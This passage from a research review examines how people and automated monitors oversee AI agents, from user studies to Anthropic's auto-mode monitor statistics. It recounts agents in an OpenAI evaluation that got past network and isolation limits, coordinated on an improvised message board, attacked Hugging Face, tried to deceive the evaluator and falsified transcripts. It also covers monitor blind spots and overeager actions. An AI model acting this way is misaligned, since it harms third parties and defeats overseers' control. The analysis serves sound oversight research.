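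Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a dilemma about how much detail to show. A list of actions detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelms readers, but a shorter summary can leave the errors out. The specification display omitted the process altogether, and participants often lost track of how the agent had reached its answer, which is probably why they went back to the full trace so often.

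There is still a good case for listing requirements and assumptions. Such a list tells people what to check, and it can include things the agent looked for and failed to find. One participant ranked the specification display first for this reason, saying that the other two had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any." Two participants used the listed assumptions to find errors. (Park and colleagues' AI judge also caught more omissions once it had a list of errors to look for.)

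The researchers ticked requirements on the list based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrote in its trace that it had met a requirement when it hadn't, the display still showed a tick, and a reader could easily mistake that tick for an independent check.

### The controlled comparison

For the last study, the team combined the most useful features into one interface and compared it with a recreation of the original. The new version kept the full trace but highlighted relevant passages, linked them to screenshots and websites, and listed requirements and assumptions. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the agent's findings contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown.

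Twelve new participants each judged four answers with one interface and four with the other. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The runs came from GPT-5. The researchers balanced the order of interfaces and tasks across participants. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They gave a yes-or-no verdict and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The counts in this table are calculated from the averages the paper reports.

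| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the old one. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because there were two fewer false alarms. This is a useful improvement, though not the one the interface was designed to produce.

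The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer were on average 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Low confidence was therefore some sign of an error, and a cautious user could have rechecked the answers they doubted. With the new interface, people were slightly more confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones.

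The paper reports these differences as Hedges' *g*. For two separate sets of judgements, the formula is

g = (1 − 3 / (4d − 1)) × (M₁ − M₀) / s,

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is their pooled standard deviation, and d is the number of judgements minus 2. The first factor corrects for small samples. For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, the difference is 1.18 points and s is about 1.34. With 11 judgements on each side, d is 20, the correction is 0.96, and g comes to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

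| Effect of the new interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when catching a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

These intervals are very wide. The accuracy interval is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit, and the time interval includes zero. The confidence interval for users' confidence only just excludes zero, and this was one of several subgroups the researchers examined, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size. If the true effect on accuracy were 0.18, a study in which everyone used both interfaces would need roughly 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, while an effect of 0.65 would need about 20.

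A study of twelve people is enough to show that a problem exists. These participants had used agents before, knew that their job was to check, and could use the web, yet they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The study doesn't show how often other users would miss errors, or which part of the new design raised confidence, though the researchers suspect the green ticks. One participant said that a reason for accepting the results was that the requirements and assumptions made sense, so the list seems to have reassured that person much as a reasonable process does.

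The set-up may also have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which would make accuracy more similar across the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. An automated version of the interface could also do worse than the one tested, because software would have to find the relevant evidence that the researchers marked by hand.

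### Where checks of a coding agent go wrong

In a larger experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) recorded how 36 people checked a coding agent's work as they completed six short programming tasks with it. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that failed an automatic test, and in two it made an error that the test didn't catch. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

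Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 undetected errors for which there was a result. Confidence was a poor guide here too, since in 79% of the tasks where participants left the error in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault, and neither would asking the agent to "check" its code. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced every task with an undetected error in this way:

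| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more errors were fixed in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, because 25 checks were too general to be of much use. Each later step succeeded about seven times out of eight. So most participants tried to check the code, but many didn't know what to look for. A display could help by showing what a passed test covers and which requirements remain untested. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, and everyone in their experiment used the same interface.

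Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the undetected errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more with the particular error, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

Participants improved from 28% to 51% after seeing how their first three programs had done, though some of that may be due to practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 undetected errors in tasks that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this result is tentative and needs further research. If it holds up, reliable agents would be harder to supervise,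 because their users would see long runs of successes between failures.

### Harmful and unrequested actions

Besides giving wrong answers, an agent may do something harmful that the user never requested, and users can't count on the agent to tell them. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, in cases where the evidence of harm appeared only on the screen. In three sets of runs, the agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of the time. They carried it out and told the user in fewer than 2% of runs in every set, so a user who read only the final message would almost never have learned of the harm.

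In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when an attacker has manipulated their agent. They gave 303 online participants three realistic tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Every task contained an attack, and participants did not know the experiment was about security. Each person saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

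| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Few people noticed an attack, even when an alert interrupted them at the right moment. The exact rates are less certain. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. With groups of 60, the difference between the reminder and the alert is three people. The overall rate of 14.1% would mean that about 43 people noticed an attack, but another table lists 85. Perhaps some percentages refer to single tasks and others to people.

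The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because every task included an attack. A warning that something may be wrong could lead people to answer "unsure" without helping them recognise an attack, so part of the apparent benefit may be extra suspicion. The alert also appeared when the output was suspicious, whereas a real one would first have to detect the problem and would sometimes interrupt people when nothing was wrong.

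Alerts helped most where people could check the output easily. In the web-search task, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. In the email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Among those who missed the attacks, the reminder and the alert often increased trust in the agent. Some participants took the warnings to mean that somebody was looking after their safety, a reaction similar to the unearned confidence in the Magentic-UI study.

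IT professionals noticed slightly less often than other participants when shown only the opening notice (6.8% versus 9.6%). The paper calls this an "expert's paradox", but the percentages represent only about five IT professionals and eleven other participants, and in the coding experiment skilled programmers caught more errors.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people doing tasks on websites by themselves with people overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent as it did them. The sites contained dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. People supervising the agent generally fell for them less often. However, they divided their attention between the agent's plan and the live view of the browser, and missed some of the agent's actions. The comparison measures how a person and an agent perform together, so it can't separate the effect of the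 display from that of the agent.

### Tools for people who build agents

Developers, by contrast, often know that a system of several agents has produced a bad result and want to find out which agent caused it. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve practitioners at one company about this problem. One complained that agents keep going after something has gone wrong. Another could follow four servers in separate windows but saw no way to do the same with 50 agents.

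The team's tool, XAgen, turns the log of a multi-agent workflow into a flowchart that lights up as the agents work. A language model evaluates each finished task against its stated goal and any expert feedback. The tool scores the model's output of "yes", "no" or "unsure" as 1, 0 or 0.5, and a ring around each box shows the average score over past runs. Users can read the model's explanations, add their own comments, change an agent's instructions and run the workflow again.

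Eight people used XAgen on one faulty workflow and an existing set-up, raw logs plus the commercial dashboard AgentOps, on another. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. Wang and colleagues say the tool helped users locate failures more easily, but this rests on the users' ratings and comments. Measuring time and accuracy is left to future work, as is testing how well the judge performs. Testing the judge matters because some participants copied its reasons straight into their revised instructions, so its mistakes could end up in the workflow.

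The flowchart was the most popular part of XAgen, though a flowchart was the least popular of the three Magentic-UI summaries. This may be because a diagram of who did what is much more useful for tracing a known fault to its source than for deciding whether there is a fault. XAgen leaves much of that decision to its automated judge.

Few of these tools have faced a comparison that could show whether they help people catch errors:

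| Tool or display | What the study compared it with | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Original Magentic-UI, opening study | Nothing | Results and checking habits |
| Flowchart, citation and specification displays | Each other, on different tasks | Verdicts and time |
| New Magentic-UI interface | The original interface | Verdicts, time and confidence |
| Interface in Dissanayake and colleagues | No other interface | Errors fixed, behaviour and confidence |
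| Warnings in Li, Dai and colleagues | Each other, with no unwarned group | Whether people noticed an attack |
| XAgen | Raw logs and AgentOps | Ratings and comments |

Only the new Magentic-UI interface was compared with an existing display with people judging both right and wrong answers, and they caught no more errors using it.

Checking a finished run is only one way to supervise an agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Better control at the start might prevent errors that people would struggle to find at the end. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues report from a user study that people can effectively supervise the plans of several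 agents by inspecting and correcting intermediate reasoning, although whether this is worthwhile depends on the effort, control and risk involved.

This is consistent with the poor results for process displays, because correcting a plan is a different task from spotting a step the agent carried out badly. The aquarium runs show the limits of planning, though. Participants could edit the plan before the agent started, but nobody could have known then that it would fail to find the youth price.

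## Evidence from systems in use

Participants in the user studies knew they were supposed to check the answers, and the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Neither is usually true when people use agents for their own work. Evidence about ordinary use comes from fieldwork, product logs and investigations of failures. It shows how people supervise agents when nobody has asked them to look for errors, but it seldom shows what share of errors they catch, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

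### Fieldwork in a fly laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's members test whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They run each task under fixed conditions and then examine the outputs, traces and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously.

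One task used tracking data from videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging the values for each fly and then across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, said the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

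Yeadon and colleagues' automated monitors were poor at catching this kind of error, where faulty steps lead to a correct answer. The laboratory caught this instance because someone read the trace and knew how the analysis should have gone. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Ryo first checked a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should alternate too, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. A second plot showed the leg's speed, with a dotted line below which the leg counted as planted. Shading marked when the fly was walking, because the labels are misleading when it is grooming or standing still.

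Passi and Singh argue that displays should concentrate on cues like these instead of showing everything an agent does. The plots let an expert rule out some errors quickly, but Ryo also described an error that they can hide. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate, so the plots can look correct. Passi and Singh use the episode to illustrate live monitoring, but Ryo was not supervising an agent live, so it is better evidence about which cues to display than about whether people can act on them in time.

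The team also debated how much guidance to give the agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, while the maximal prompt cost more to run. Ordinary users don't mind giving away the solution, but writing it down uses up some of the time that delegating was supposed to save. A minimal prompt also helps with monitoring because it makes the agent's own assumptions easier to see.

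Fieldwork like this can show that a type of failure occurs and how people found it, but not how often it occurs. The laboratory's members are also experts whose project is to evaluate agents, so they probably check more carefully than most users. Even experts would struggle to read everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. They recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. This is sensible but unproven, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface had links of this kind and participants caught no more errors with it.

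Confirmation prompts are easy to count, and Passi and Singh also observe that companies often find them easier to build than a clear record of the agent's work.

### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits differ with experience. It counts interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

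| Measure | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permission prompts that users accepted | 97% |
| Plan rejection | Plans that users turned down when asked to approve them | 39% |
| Full automatic approval | Sessions that ran without any manual approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruption | Turns in which the user stopped Claude while it was working | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
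| Bypass | Interactive sessions that started with permission checks switched off | 25% |

A 97% approval rate is compatible with excellent supervision and with almost none. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user rejects all ten, and another 20 for other reasons. A careless user rejects 30 at random and on average catches fewer than one of the ten. Both approve 97%. In general,

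rejection rate = b × h + (1 − b) × f,

where b is the base rate of dangerous commands, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The rejection rate alone can't show whether b is low because the agent is good or h is low because the user isn't paying attention.

The much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with some requests. They may read a plan more carefully than a command that follows dozens of others. But plans may also need changing more often, and people may reject one just to ask for a different approach.

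To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

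This is good evidence that people approve many prompts without reading them properly. The exact rate may not apply to developers working on their own projects, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so the fall from 17% to 5% could mean that the testers became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve anything.

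It is also unclear why experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary, which is plausible and would explain why automatic approvals and interruptions rise together. Interruptions could also rise because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer use them to correct the agent and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up earlier.

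Many interruptions were unrelated to catching errors. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to users finding Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone. A falling interruption rate can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

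Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message), 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement also doesn't mean that anyone had read the action, let alone judged it correctly.

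### Handing approvals to an automated monitor

Anthropic responded to careless approval by handing most approvals to an automated monitor. It announced that this "auto mode" would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced a similar change for most of its Claude apps. The monitor checks commands, web requests and other actions with real potential for harm before they run. It does not check file reads and edits inside the user's project. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

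In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the monitor blocked it because the action didn't match the request.

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When the team included both, the monitor did worse on a test of "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. This is consistent with *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, where rationalisations misled a small monitor. Anthropic still sees a use for reading the reasoning, which could reveal a bad intention behind harmless-looking actions.

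The monitor's first stage makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons at greater length about whatever the first has flagged.

| Version | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. The sensitivity index d′, calculated from these rates, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage makes the monitor better at distinguishing overeager actions from acceptable ones, as well as less likely to flag actions overall. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user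 as having consented to it.

All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excluded overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those were subtler, the monitor would probably miss more of them.

The monitor blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the monitor would have allowed.

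The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the tasks they attempted. The comparison also leaves out every session the safety systems didn't flag. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if its users were no safer.

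Anthropic sells the product, chose the measures and used a model to grade the sessions. It did commission some outside testing from Apollo Research, a safety company, which attacked the monitor with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

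In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have contact with the internet or each other, but they got around both restrictions and coordinated through a message board they improvised on an internal server for software packages.

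OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes several occasions on which its staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate intervention |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
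| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, tightened access and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

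OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to them came six days later and was triggered by their separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face had discovered and disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitoring therefore helped explain the attack but did not detect it in time to stop it.

On 27 June, a tool raised the alert and responders investigated it and found the message board, but the opportunity was missed when on-call staff judged that the run could continue. On 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. A better display of the agents' activity might have helped, but so would a better procedure for passing on what the responders had found.

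According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. An incident report works backwards from the incident, so it has no comparison group of harmless alerts.

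### What the traces revealed afterwards

The alerts came from security tools and the monitoring systems that responded to the outage. The chains of thought became important later, when OpenAI reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI found that the models had written openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the evaluator, and that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident.

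During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A fleet dashboard that showed only the overall rate would not have shown this rise. Unsolved tasks may have been one cause of the communication. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

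These results support the idea that chains of thought contain useful warnings. They are weaker evidence that a monitor would have caught the behaviour as it developed, because the reviewers already knew what they were looking for. OpenAI says hindsight helped it find more of the relevant cases. A monitor running in May would have had to detect a new kind of misbehaviour without raising too many false alarms on ordinary runs.

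The same caution applies to auto-review, an OpenAI feature in which a second model checks risky actions by its coding agent, Codex. Auto-review was not running during the evaluations, but OpenAI later tried it on some of the runs involved in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this test, and the test can't show what staff would have done with the flags.

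### How outsiders read 70,000 messages

OpenAI also invited outside investigators, who reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

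The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the messages and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts with full chains of thought. They couldn't read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable." The model that sorted the messages was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories.

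They also took a random sample of 30 agents' runs. Nine had received work that traced back to one agent, which had taken on the role of coordinator and assigned work to others. This suggests that the share across all runs was between 17% and 48% (95% interval), which is imprecise but enough to show that the coordinator was important.

Understanding the traces also required knowledge that wasn't in them. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the messages, meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Someone reading a single trace on a dashboard could easily make the same mistake and never discover it.

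The traces contained an account of why the agents acted as they did. Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the scoring system pass them anyway. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks but joined in regardless. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference affects prevention, because protecting the answers would do little to stop agents that wanted information about the scoring.

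The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. In some cases, the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims conflict unless they refer to different records. The safest records for monitoring are those the agent cannot alter.

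### Changes and independent scrutiny

OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. It then announced tighter isolation for research agents and several changes to monitoring:

- a common minimum of monitoring across its research systems, with more sensors on individual machines;
- more monitoring of chains of thought;
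- a tool for quickly stopping all evaluations of a given type;
- a centralised process for responding to incidents.

The last two most directly address the failures before the attack, when staff saw warning signs but let the agents continue or allowed similar work to resume.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well the changes work, and they have only OpenAI's account of the earlier failures. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's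 models.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. That would reduce reliance on developers' own accounts, but it would still miss incidents that nobody detected.

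OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls and detection systems work. Because OpenAI knows when it has launched a probe, it can count how many probes its systems detect and measure how long detection takes. This gives it one way to estimate how much misbehaviour those systems miss. If it published those figures along with the number of false alarms, outsiders would have a measured detection rate for a monitoring system in use, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that the probes imitate.

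## How the work of monitoring grows with the number of agents

Even a monitor with a known detection rate creates work, because someone has to read what it flags and decide what to do. One person can carefully check a few runs a day, but some companies now run thousands of agents. Whether reviewers can keep up depends mostly on how often the monitor flags traces with no problems.

### Alerts, minutes and staff

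The time reviewers need is

review time = (true alerts + false alerts) × minutes per alert.

With N traces a day, base rate b, hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and m minutes per alert, this becomes

T = N × [b × h + (1 − b) × f] × m.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents produce 100,000 traces a day, and 10 of them are bad. An automated monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 of the bad traces and about 1,000 of the sound ones. Reviewing these alerts at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about 109 alerts and 9 hours of work.

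| Arrangement | Traces people read per day | Bad traces among them (of 10) | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 100,000 | 10 | 8,333 hours |
| Monitor with 1% false alarms | 1,009 | 9 | 84 hours |
| Same monitor, stricter threshold (0.1%) | 107 | 7 | 9 hours |
| Better monitor with 0.1% false alarms | 109 | 9 | 9 hours |

When faults are this rare, nearly all the work comes from false alarms, so T is close to N × f × m. A company that runs ten times as many agents can keep the same number of reviewers only if it cuts the false-alarm rate to a tenth.

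An easy way to lower the false-alarm rate is to raise the monitor's threshold for flagging, but this also lowers the hit rate. The monitor in the example has a d′ of 3.6, about the same as the two-stage monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. At that d′, the hit rate is about 70% when the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and about 46% when it is 0.01%. Keeping the hit rate at 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a better monitor, with a d′ of about 4.4.

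Five minutes per alert is probably optimistic. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had about that long for each answer and missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. If reviewers of alerts did no better, they would recognise about five of the nine bad traces, although an alert should help by showing them where to look. Runs are also getting longer, and few people could judge a 16-hour run in five minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least that long, which was close to the limit of what METR could measure.

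A small shortage of reviewers also turns into a long delay. If ten people each work eight hours a day and each day's alerts take 84 hours to review, the backlog grows by four hours a day. After a month, a new alert waits a day and a half, which is most of the roughly two days that the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

Companies will feel this as a limit on how much they gain from agents. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

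1 / [(1 − p) + p / s].

If review used to take a fifth of the time spent on a job and agents now do everything else instantly, the job gets only five times faster. Any further gain has to come from reviewing faster or reviewing less.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* named oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor, which checks every action before it runs, analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

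If a person had spent ten seconds on each of those decisions, the work would have taken 2.8 million hours that month, enough to occupy about 17,000 full-time staff. People could not feasibly approve every action at this volume.

A second, offline system reads transcripts after the event, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies it reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one to two million.

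The filtering keeps the human workload small. If each case takes half an hour, reviewing 50 cases takes 25 hours a week. If people had to review all 100,000 flagged transcripts at five minutes each, Anthropic would need about 208 full-time reviewers.

Neither report gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, but the counts limit how high the false-alarm rates could be. Even if all 50 escalated cases were harmless, reviewers would be seeing at most about one in a million harmless transcripts. The online monitor made roughly 21,000 blocks in August, so it wrongly blocked at most about 0.002% of decisions. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions. At that rate, the online monitor would have wrongly blocked about four million decisions in August. It may block less readily than auto mode, or the billion decisions may include many trivial ones that auto mode wouldn't check.

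The counts put no such limit on misses. If "highest-priority" means the top 50 transcripts that reviewers have time to read, the hit rate must fall as the number of real problems rises. In a week with 200 bad transcripts, at least 150 would go unreviewed, however well the system ranked them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more AI research, because the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not capture this. Anthropic's counts are a start towards such metrics, and the company plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor them.

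### What each shortcut gives up

Random sampling is the simplest way to reduce the reading. In the 100,000-trace example, reading a random 1% takes 83 hours, almost exactly as long as reading the monitor's alerts. But the sample would contain a bad trace on about one day in ten, while the alerts contain nine bad traces a day.

Sampling works much better for estimating how common something is. Wijk and colleagues needed only 30 runs to establish that one coordinating agent had influenced a large share of the attack. Rare faults need far bigger samples. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in n random traces, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/n, so 1,000 clean traces are still compatible with 300 bad ones a day. Sampling the traces that the monitor passed is still worthwhile, because reviewers who read only alerts never learn what kinds of fault the monitor misses.

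Risk-based triage sends human reviewers the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and limits that users set. Microsoft has likewise argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

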